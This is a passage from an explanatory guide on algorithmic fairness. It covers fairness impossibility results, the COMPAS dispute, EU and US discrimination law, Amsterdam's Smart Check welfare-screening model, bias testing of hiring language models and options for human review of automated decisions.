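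*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores. It considers three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the predicted property receive the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not have it. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction. They can hold approximately only if one of those two cases approximately holds. The proof applies regardless of how the scores are produced, so replacing the model with caseworkers who estimate risks would not avoid the problem.

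In the example, the benefits office could equalise the false positive rates in several ways, each with a cost:

- It could lower group B's rate to 5% while keeping its flags 80% reliable. It would then find only 30% of the overpaid claims in group B and miss 280 of 400.
- It could lower group B's rate to 5% and still find 80% of the overpaid claims, but only with a more accurate model for group B. The flags there would then be 91% reliable, against 80% in group A.
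- It could make the model worse for group A until the rate there also reached 13.3%. About 107 correctly paid claimants in group A would be wrongly flagged instead of 40, and nobody in group B would be better off.

These proofs still allow a developer to satisfy any one of the measures. A gap may also be much larger than different base rates require, because the model has poor data on one group. People who take the proofs to mean that algorithmic fairness is impossible, or that base rates make every gap unavoidable, are therefore mistaken. Chouldechova also found that a small compromise, letting the reliability of flags differ slightly between groups, greatly widened the range of possible error rates. The proofs do not show which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly made no recommendation about that.

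### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over fairness measures concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. US courts have used such scores in decisions about bail and sentencing. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers found that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

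Chouldechova re-examined the data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and confirmed that each side was right about its own measure. The error rates were unequal, and the ratings were equally reliable. In these data 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years, so at any cut-off where the ratings were equally reliable, the error rates had to differ. Different criminal histories did not fully explain the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

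Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping the ratings equally reliable would have made COMPAS miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

The choice between the measures should depend mainly on what a court does with the score. If a high rating leads to a longer sentence, false positives mean longer sentences for people who would not have reoffended, and Chouldechova showed that a gap in false positive rates then becomes a gap in average sentences. If a high rating gets someone more help to avoid reoffending, being flagged may be an advantage, and the more serious error may be to miss someone who needed help. ProPublica's measure is therefore more important for punishment, though a judge who sees the score also has good reason to want it to mean the same thing for everyone.

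Both sides also relied on records that may be wrong. The data include only the offences that came to the authorities' attention, and according to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. Calibration, predictive parity and the error rates would then all be measured against a distorted record.

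### How the measures relate to discrimination law

EU law distinguishes two main kinds of discrimination. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably than a person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. A lender discriminates directly if it gives women lower scores because they are women. Direct discrimination does not require intent (Meding, 2025, *It's complicated*), so the lender cannot defend itself by saying that nobody meant the model to treat women worse. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Scoring people by postcode, for example, may be indirect discrimination if it mainly disadvantages an ethnic minority.

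US law draws a similar line, but intent plays a larger part. *Disparate treatment* is intentional discrimination. *Disparate impact* arises when a neutral practice has a disproportionate effect on a protected group. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where an employer required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, although neither was significantly related to doing the job well. In 1991, Congress wrote a three-step test into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. The worker must first show that a specific practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

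Fairness measures correspond only loosely to these legal tests. A gap in selection rates can help establish indirect discrimination or disparate impact. Comparing equally qualified people is relevant to the employer's defence, because it shows how much of the gap comes from a factor they can justify. Error rates and calibration have no fixed legal role, but they can be evidence of whether a practice is justified.

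The US *four-fifths rule* comes closest to a legal formula for fairness. Under the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, a selection rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer's screening tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women for interviews, the ratio is 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold. An employer can justify a lower ratio, and a ratio above 0.8 does not guarantee that a practice is lawful. Even so, developers commonly treat a ratio above 0.8 as fair under the law, according to *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026).

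The ratio also has weaknesses. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one fewer man and one more woman would have closed the gap. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that fixed thresholds often raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones, and recommends statistical tests suited to the size of the group. The result also depends on whether the employer compares pass rates or rejection rates. If 99% of men and 97% of women pass an automated screening, the ratio of pass rates is 0.98, but the system rejects women three times as often as men.

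### The US retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds. The Education Department did the same for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped using disparate impact in discrimination cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

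The government set out its case most fully in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June. The Office argues that almost every hiring practice affects some group more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will adjust decisions by race to even out the numbers, which is itself discrimination. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that the city had acted unlawfully. The Office concludes that disparate-impact liability is constitutional only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination, and that an employer only needs to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

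Defenders of disparate impact can cite the reasoning in *Griggs* that Congress aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. A pointless requirement that keeps out Black applicants harms them whether or not anyone intended it. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), objected to its plan to stop investigating disparate impact because employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders have called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers.

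The government's concern about racial balancing is valid in system design. An employer that equalises error rates by setting a different cut-off for each race treats applicants differently because of race, which is legally dangerous under *Ricci*. But the proposed standard would give little protection against biased models. Developers train a model to find patterns that correlate with a result such as good performance reviews, so nearly any trained model can pass a test of plausible job-relatedness. Intent is also hard to prove when the bias comes from old data and nobody chose it. Much of the unfairness a hiring model can cause would therefore fall outside the law as the Office of Legal Counsel reads it.

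The opinion does not change the statute. Workers can still sue over disparate impact under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws. The four-fifths rule may soon disappear from the EEOC's guidance. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the agency planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan went to the White House for review in October. Withdrawal would remove the accepted method for showing that a test is valid, but employers would still be liable if they could not show it. An employer that stopped measuring selection rates would therefore give up useful evidence for its own defence.

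### Why no general law prescribes one measure

Discrimination law covers hiring, housing, schooling and other decisions, and no single measure suits all of them. Courts must also judge whether a disadvantage is justified, which depends on the purpose of the decision and the available alternatives as well as the size of the gap. If a legislature required equal selection rates everywhere, a hospital could not require nursing licences whenever men and women held them at different rates. If it required both error rates and the reliability of flags to be equal across groups, almost no useful system could comply. New York City's rules on bias audits prescribe a ratio for hiring tools but set no minimum that a tool must meet.

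The AI Act also leaves the choice open. It requires providers of high-risk systems to assess risks to fundamental rights, examine their data for bias and reduce any bias they find. Meding notes that these duties mainly concern the data that go into a system. Rules on biased outputs apply only to systems that keep learning after launch, whose outputs can distort the data they later learn from. Providers must state in the technical documentation which metrics they used for potentially discriminatory impacts, but they choose those metrics themselves.

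Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, argue that this vagueness exposes companies to legal risk and will deter investment. They propose industry standards and a public dashboard where companies would show which measures they chose and whether anyone had audited the results. Meding warns of the opposite danger, "fairness hacking", in which a company calculates many measures and publishes the one that makes its system look fair. Disclosure reduces that danger only if the company chose the measure before it saw the results, or publishes the other measures too.

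### Choosing a measure and recording the choice

In practice many teams never make a deliberate choice. In the interviews for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), 16 of 26 practitioners described putting functional features ahead of fairness, and 11 described a lack of fairness techniques. A team can do better by working through these steps before testing the model:

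1. Write down what happens to a person who is flagged and to one who is not, and which mistake does more harm. If a wrong flag does more harm, start with false positive rates. If missing someone does, start with true positive rates.
2. Ask how far the recorded outcomes can be trusted. If they mainly reflect whom officials chose to investigate, error rates based on them will repeat that pattern, and the team needs better data or a comparison of selection rates.
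3. List the qualifications that may justify a difference between groups, with the legal or practical reason for each.
4. Consult people whom the system will affect. In *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of credit decisions, only 6 of 26 participants applied the same measure to every characteristic they considered. The usual practice of using one measure for sex, age and ethnicity alike may therefore miss what people care about.
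5. Choose one main measure, the largest acceptable gap and the smallest group for which a result is meaningful. Choose two or three other measures to report alongside it.
6. Record who made the choice and when, which measures the team rejected and why, and what will happen if the system fails.

In its record, the benefits office might name the false positive rate as its main measure, because an investigation delays payments that families need for rent. It might set the largest acceptable gap between groups at three percentage points. The office would also report the reliability of flags and the share of overpaid claims that it finds. It would reject equal selection rates because random audits show that overpayments are more common in group B.

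The model in the example fails this requirement, with a gap of 8.3 points. The office then has to respond without quietly switching to the false discovery rate, on which the groups are equal. It could collect better data on group B, or keep paying people during an investigation so that a wrong flag does less harm. If it concludes that a larger gap is acceptable, the record should show who decided that and why. Such fairness requirements leave room for judgement, but they let a reviewer or court examine that judgement later.

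### What group measures leave out

A system can satisfy a group measure and still treat individuals unjustly. A false positive rate of 5% in both groups does not help the claimants who were wrongly flagged, and an office could equalise its selection rates by picking people in one group at random. *Individual fairness* requires that similar people receive similar results, but it is difficult to decide who counts as similar. For example, someone has to judge whether a career break should matter when comparing two applicants with the same income.

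Measures of results also reveal little about how a system reached them. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one factor and penalises it on another, so the effects cancel out and the selection rates look equal. Ferrara's test measures how much each factor contributed to the model's decisions, and checks whether those contributions reveal a person's group. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a different approach, which is to ask people which facts about a person are fair to use. One version counts the share of people who accept every factor in the model, and another lets them change their minds if a factor makes the model more accurate.

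A deeper objection is that group measures take existing inequality as given. If one group defaults more often because its members have long been paid less, a calibrated credit score will accurately predict those defaults and help lenders charge that group more. The wealth gap may then keep growing even if every loan is priced according to risk. Ferrara similarly criticizes methods that treat people as isolated individuals, because their opportunities also depend on networks and institutions.

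These criticisms are sound, but they are reasons to combine group measures with safeguards for individuals, such as appeals. Those safeguards cannot reveal a disparity between groups by themselves. Comparing groups can also help identify causes of a disparity outside the model. If the benefits office finds that many overpayments in group B come from a confusing form, it can rewrite the form. If the new form halved group B's base rate to 20%, and the model still caught the same share of overpayments with equally reliable flags, group B's false positive rate would fall from 13.3% to 5%, the same as group A's.

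## Testing a model for bias and correcting it

Once a team has chosen a fairness measure and the largest gap it will accept, it can test the model against that limit. The work goes in this order:

1. Check the *labels*, the recorded outcomes from which the model learns.
2. Look for *proxies*, features that indirectly reveal a protected characteristic.
3. Measure errors by group, on data that resemble the cases the model will meet.
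4. Correct the model if a gap is too large.
5. Measure again, including groups that the correction did not target.
6. Run the model on new cases without letting its output affect anyone.
7. Run a live pilot, with a written rule for stopping it.

Amsterdam took most of these steps with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, but still abandoned it. The case is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists its code, documents and results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* provides the technical analysis. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the people who built the model and those who opposed it.

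### What Smart Check was for

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those investigations, and treat groups more equally than its caseworkers did. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

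The city chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature raised or lowered a score. Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. Any application scoring above 0.56 went to the investigators. Explanations of individual scores do not reveal disparities between groups, so the city also needed statistical tests.

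### Checking the labels and looking for proxies

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labeled as "investigation worthy" or not. It admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher at the University of Amsterdam whose lab the city consulted, warned that models built on historical data reproduce historical biases.

*Label bias* is hard to detect because the labels used to test the model can be biased too. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom made a serious error, but caseworkers distrust group B and wrongly label another 50 of its members as having made one. A model that reproduces the labels perfectly would wrongly flag 50 people in group B and none in group A, but a test against the same labels would find no mistakes.

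To look for this problem, a team can remove names and nationalities from a few hundred old files, have two investigators judge them independently, and compare their verdicts with the original labels for each group. It should also check a random sample of applications that nobody flagged. This means examining people nobody suspects, so the sample should be small and the checks mild.

The city kept gender, nationality and age out of the model and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes, but its first model was still biased. Several harmless-looking features can together act as a proxy. For example, a person with few registered addresses and no previous benefits may be more likely to have arrived in the country recently. A team can test for this by training a second model to predict nationality from the same 15 features. If it does much better than guessing, the features together reveal nationality,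 and the team has to decide which of them it can justify. Dropping a feature may make the model less accurate, since someone's housing situation, for instance, can affect how much welfare they are due.

Test data should include nationality even if the model does not use it. Amsterdam could not have discovered the problem without that information.

### What the first model got wrong

The city ran the first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results by nationality:

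| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The first three measures show worse treatment of non-Dutch applicants, but the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a larger share of the flags against them were wrong.

The size of the disparity also depends on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in their group (the false positive share), but 70% more likely as a share of those who did not need investigating (the false positive rate). The figures differ because the groups had different base rates, meaning the share of applicants who did need investigating. Wrongly flagged applicants made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants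 and 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating, so about 40% of the group did not need investigating and 60% did. The same calculation gives a base rate of 47% for Dutch applicants.

The city chose the false positive share as its main measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. Lighthouse Reports sometimes calls the city's target the false positive rate, but the two measures can lead to different conclusions. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.70% and nothing else had changed, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. The city was concerned about harm to people investigated without cause. Only people who have done nothing wrong can suffer that harm, and the false positive rate measures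 their risk directly, so it would have suited the city's reasoning better.

The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found the opposite pattern: they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

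### Why the test data have to be realistic

More than half of the cases in the training data were "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model can look far better on such data than it will in use. Suppose that 70 out of 1,000 Dutch applicants needed investigating and the first model kept the error rates it had in the test. It would flag 31 of those 70 and 240 of the other 930, so almost nine in ten flags would be wrong, compared with four in ten in the test.

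Unrepresentative data can also create a disparity between groups. *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, published on openresearch.amsterdam, describes another model, whose test data lacked cases that had started without a report. The city's data scientists suspected that this gap contributed to the disparity. When they mixed old and new cases so that the data included cases started with and without a report, the average distance of the false positive rate ratios from equality fell from 0.40 to 0.16, which supported their suspicion.

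### How reweighting works

To correct Smart Check, the city used *reweighting*, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Suppose the training data contain 400 non-Western applicants, of whom 240 (60%) have the label "investigation worthy", and 600 Western applicants, of whom 280 (47%) have it. Overall, 52% of the cases have the label. A common formula for the weight of each combination of group and label is:

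weight = (share in the group × share with the label) / share with both

For non-Western applicants with the label, this gives a weight of 0.4 × 0.52 / 0.24, or 0.87. For Western applicants with the label, the weight is 1.11. For applicants without the label, the weights are 1.2 if they are non-Western and 0.9 if they are Western. After weighting, 52% of each group counts as investigation worthy, so the model is less likely to associate features typical of non-Western applicants with errors. Amsterdam shifted the weights in the same directions.

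The correction worked on the city's chosen measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and so did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The gap between men and women remained because the city had not tried to correct it. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that difference grew too. The city later said its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. The city appears to have tested the correction on the same applications that had revealed the bias. A fresh batch would have been a stricter test.

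### The pilot and the end of the project

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened almost 1,600 real applications. A flag could now lead to an investigation with real consequences, although staff checked each flag first and a person made the final decision.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also increased the number of investigations, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Rutger Groot Wassink, responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the council in late November 2023 that the pilot would stop. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

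Nobody has fully explained the failure. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low for real applicants, given how many of the training cases were worth investigating. Raising the threshold could have fixed that, but a low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction. Chance may have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. If the shares were 30% and 36.6%, chance would be a poor explanation. In both cases women are wrongly flagged 22% more often than men, so a pilot report should include the counts as well as the ratio.

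The city judged the pilot on whether the model was unbiased and whether it outperformed caseworkers. When the results were poor, the people running the pilot disagreed about what to do. Paul de Koning, who managed it, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, but wanted about 12 more months to improve the model.

A rule agreed in advance would have made this decision less political. A benefits office could, for example, commit to stopping the pilot if, after 2,000 applications, the gap in false positive rates exceeds three percentage points and is too large to be explained by chance. It would also stop if the model's flags are no more reliable than those of caseworkers who screen a random share of applications in the same months. To measure the false positive rate, the office would also have to check a random sample of unflagged applications. Lighthouse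 Reports points out that Amsterdam could no longer compare the model with caseworkers because it let the model fully replace their screening during the pilot.

The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as "out of use" but still includes more equal treatment and better selection than staff among its advantages. Those claims came from tests before the pilot. An organisation that publishes early results should update them when later results are worse.

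### What people concluded from Smart Check

City officials saw the system as a reasonable attempt to improve a flawed process. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had once investigated fraud, wanted to check only the people who needed checking. Bodaar later said the city had perhaps started with too complicated a system and would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

The critics thought the project was wrong from the start. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to judging people by data about past behaviour, and argued that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off without anyone noticing. The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age. It then asked the city to stop altogether, arguing that screening everyone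 was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure excludes honest mistakes, which the model was also meant to find, but the objection to giving every applicant a risk score does not depend on the exact percentage. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, complained that councillors had learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, and asked whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents.

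Others could reasonably say that the process worked, since the city tested an idea on a limited scale, found that it failed, and stopped before it could harm more people. That view is largely right about the decision to stop. A model that increases investigations without finding more errors has no benefit that could justify the intrusion, whether or not it is biased.

But stopping the model did not make the screening fair. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. It could have used what it had learned to retrain caseworkers and keep measuring their errors, without any algorithm.

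### Whether narrowing one gap always widens another

Lighthouse Reports argues that when base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. This claim is stronger than the theorems by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues, which prove that certain measures cannot all be equal across groups at once, but do not rule out that the gaps could all shrink.

Smart Check's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose that better data had halved both the wrong flags and the missed cases in each group, while the base rates stayed at 60% and 47%. The gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would have changed as follows:

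| Gap in percentage points | First model | With half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 1.1 |

All four gaps narrow, but they could not all reach zero, because even a perfect model would flag 60% of one group and 47% of the other.

Trade-offs are much more likely when a team only moves errors from one group to another, as Amsterdam found with reweighting. But a team that believes every improvement must cause an equal problem elsewhere has little reason to look for better data.

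### Comparing the corrections

A team can change the data, the training or the threshold:

| Correction | How it works | Cost | Legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | Relabel cases, or add missing kinds of cases | Slow, and may require new investigations | Data protection rules on collecting and reusing data |
| Reweighting | Change how much each training case counts | Can worsen results for other groups | Needs group data during training |
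| Fairness penalty | Train the model to minimise its errors plus a penalty for gaps between groups | A larger penalty usually reduces accuracy | Needs group data during training |
| New threshold for everyone | Raise or lower the score that triggers a flag | Fewer wrong flags mean more missed cases | Few, but gaps may remain |
| Separate thresholds | Flag groups at different scores | Needs each person's group at the time of the decision | Likely direct discrimination |

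Separate thresholds are the most precise way to equalise a chosen rate, but they also carry the most legal risk. If the office flagged Dutch applicants at 0.56 and non-Dutch applicants at 0.62, a Dutch and a non-Dutch applicant who both scored 0.60 would be treated differently because of their nationality. Reweighting or a penalty produces a model that applies one rule to everyone, which is easier to defend, although group membership still influenced the rule.

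Improving the data should usually come first, because it is the only correction in the table that can reduce errors for every group. The others all rely on the existing labels. If caseworkers wrongly labelled 50 people in group B, a penalty that equalises error rates measured against those labels would preserve the mistake.

### Why testing for bias needs sensitive data

An organisation cannot compare groups unless it knows who belongs to them. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of the hiring system at Barcelona's public employment service, which found that 24% of entries in the service's records lacked the candidate's gender and 14.5% lacked the country of origin.

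EU data protection law gives extra protection to *special categories* of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. An organisation therefore needs a specific exception to test for bias by ethnic origin. It can usually test for bias by sex, age or nationality under the ordinary rules, because these are not special categories.

The AI Act contains such an exception. Its Article 10 also requires providers to examine their data for bias, which *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) describes as a new obligation. The duty extends to design choices, the origin of the data and how the provider prepared them (*Article 10*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A provider of a model like Smart Check would therefore have to account for its use of past investigations.

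In July 2026, the European Union widened the exception and moved it from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Organisations can already rely on it, although the Article 10 duties have not started yet.

An organisation that uses special-category data under Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
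- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

The Commission had proposed lowering the standard from strict necessity to simple necessity, but the legislators refused, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). The EU's data protection bodies had also asked to keep the stricter standard, National Law Review reports. The Dutch tax authority's use of nationality as a risk indicator supports their caution, because it showed how officials can misuse such data. The opposite risk is that a cautious organisation decides not to test for bias at all, particularly if it is a deployer, since Article 4a does not require deployers to test.

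In practice, strict necessity means trying less intrusive methods first. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) applied one such method to a risk profile for student grants. Its tool searches for clusters of similar cases that the system treats unusually, without needing data on anyone's ethnicity. The tool cannot show which protected group the people in a cluster belong to, so a cluster only indicates where to investigate further. A suspicious cluster gives the organisation a much stronger case for using ethnic data on a limited sample.

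Two of the conditions make good testing harder. An organisation that deletes the data after correcting a bias has to collect them again to find out whether the correction lasted, and Smart Check shows that a correction may not last. The ban on access by other parties also makes outside audits harder. Amsterdam's arrangement with Lighthouse Reports offers a way round this. The journalists sent their tests to the city, which ran them on the real data and returned only totals, so it shared no personal records. However, the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

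### Testing hiring systems and language models

Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at the Barcelona service between 2017 and 2022. Staff there searched for candidates on a commercial platform and drew up shortlists for employers. Overall, men and women had statistically indistinguishable outcomes. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, women were shortlisted at 0.786 times the rate of men, and for women aged 46 to 55 the ratio was 0.77, so De Zwart's worry about combinations of characteristics was realistic. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but did not appear in the records, an absence that an error test on the people in a system cannot reveal.

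The service could not inspect the platform's ranking method, which belonged to the vendor. Employers who screen résumés with a large language model have a similar problem, because they usually know little about its training data and cannot check its labels. They can still test the model with pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models for hiring bias. They used about 6,000 real US job postings to create 24,024 pairs of candidates with the same education and work history, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. Each model was asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen, and had to answer "yes" or "no". GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points in an earlier experiment with human recruiters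 at large US companies. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also favoured women.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models to behave well caused the reversal. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their evidence for the earlier period comes from a single model. A preference for Black applicants or for women is still unequal treatment, and an employer cannot offset it against someone else's bias in the other direction.

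Gaps in percentage points can also mislead because they don't account for the overall acceptance rate. Claude 3 Haiku accepted about 25% of candidates and favoured women by 5.8 points, so it accepted roughly 28% of women and 22% of men. The ratio of those rates is about 0.79, just below the US four-fifths threshold. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 42% of candidates with a gap of 3 points between Black and white names, which gives a ratio of about 0.93.

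A screener that picked candidates at random would pass all of these tests. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore also tested whether models choose the better-qualified candidate. They generated résumés that met the requirements of 186 job descriptions, then added or removed qualifications to create pairs in which one candidate was clearly better. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs, but many models scored below 95%. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models often picked one instead of declining to choose, and some favoured Black candidates and women in certain occupations, such as software engineering.

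An employer should run both kinds of test with its own job advertisements and instructions, since the wording can affect the result. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes research in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job postings when it assessed candidates. The employer should also repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model. Across three OpenAI models released between 2023 and 2026, the racial gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white names to 0.61 in favour of Black names, and then to no significant gap.

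## Deciding which decisions a person must take

Even a model that treats groups equally gets some individual cases wrong. An employer whose résumé screener shows no racial gap still has to decide whether someone should read each application before a rejection goes out or only if the applicant complains.

### Five ways to divide the work

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications a month and its model recommends refusing 2,000 of them. The table shows five ways to involve loan officers. The hours are hypothetical, based on an officer taking 15 minutes to decide a case, 6 minutes to review a recommendation and 30 minutes to handle a complaint.

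| What the officer does | Hours a month | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides each case, with the model's advice | 2,500 | The officer can weigh unusual facts | Slow, and officers differ from one another |
| Reviews every output before it takes effect | 1,000 | Can stop an error before it does harm | Officers tend to approve without checking |
| Reviews only doubtful cases (500 of them) | 125 | Puts effort where the model is least certain | Nobody sees the model's confident errors |
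| Reviews refusals on request (100 of them) | 50 | The applicant supplies new information | Many people never ask |
| Supervises totals | 20 | Reveals sudden changes and gaps between groups | Does not help any individual |

Higher-stakes decisions usually arise less often. A bank cannot have someone approve every card payment, because the customer is waiting at the till, but an officer can spend an hour reviewing a case before the bank calls in a mortgage.

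Reversibility matters as much as the size of the harm. If fraud software blocks a card by mistake, an officer can unblock it the same day. An employer cannot do much for a wrongly rejected applicant once someone else has the job, so a review on request comes too late unless it is very fast.

Whether human review helps depends partly on what the reviewer knows, which is easy to overlook. A caseworker who can phone a claimant may learn that last month's income was a one-off payment. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it has little to add, and may make the result worse by overruling the model on a hunch. Before paying for 1,000 hours of review, the bank should ask what its officers could find out that is not already in the model's data.

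Reviewing only cases with low confidence scores may save time, but it relies on the model's score being low when its output is wrong. The score may be very high even if an applicant's file contains someone else's debt. Robodebt's income averaging likewise produced an exact figure for every false debt.

Human review on request fails when people do not know they can ask for it. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

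Most organisations should combine these arrangements. A benefits office could let software approve simple claims at once, have an officer decide every refusal and have an analyst monitor the totals. Even automatic approvals carry some risk, because a claimant who is overpaid may have to repay the money years later.

### What Article 22 prohibits

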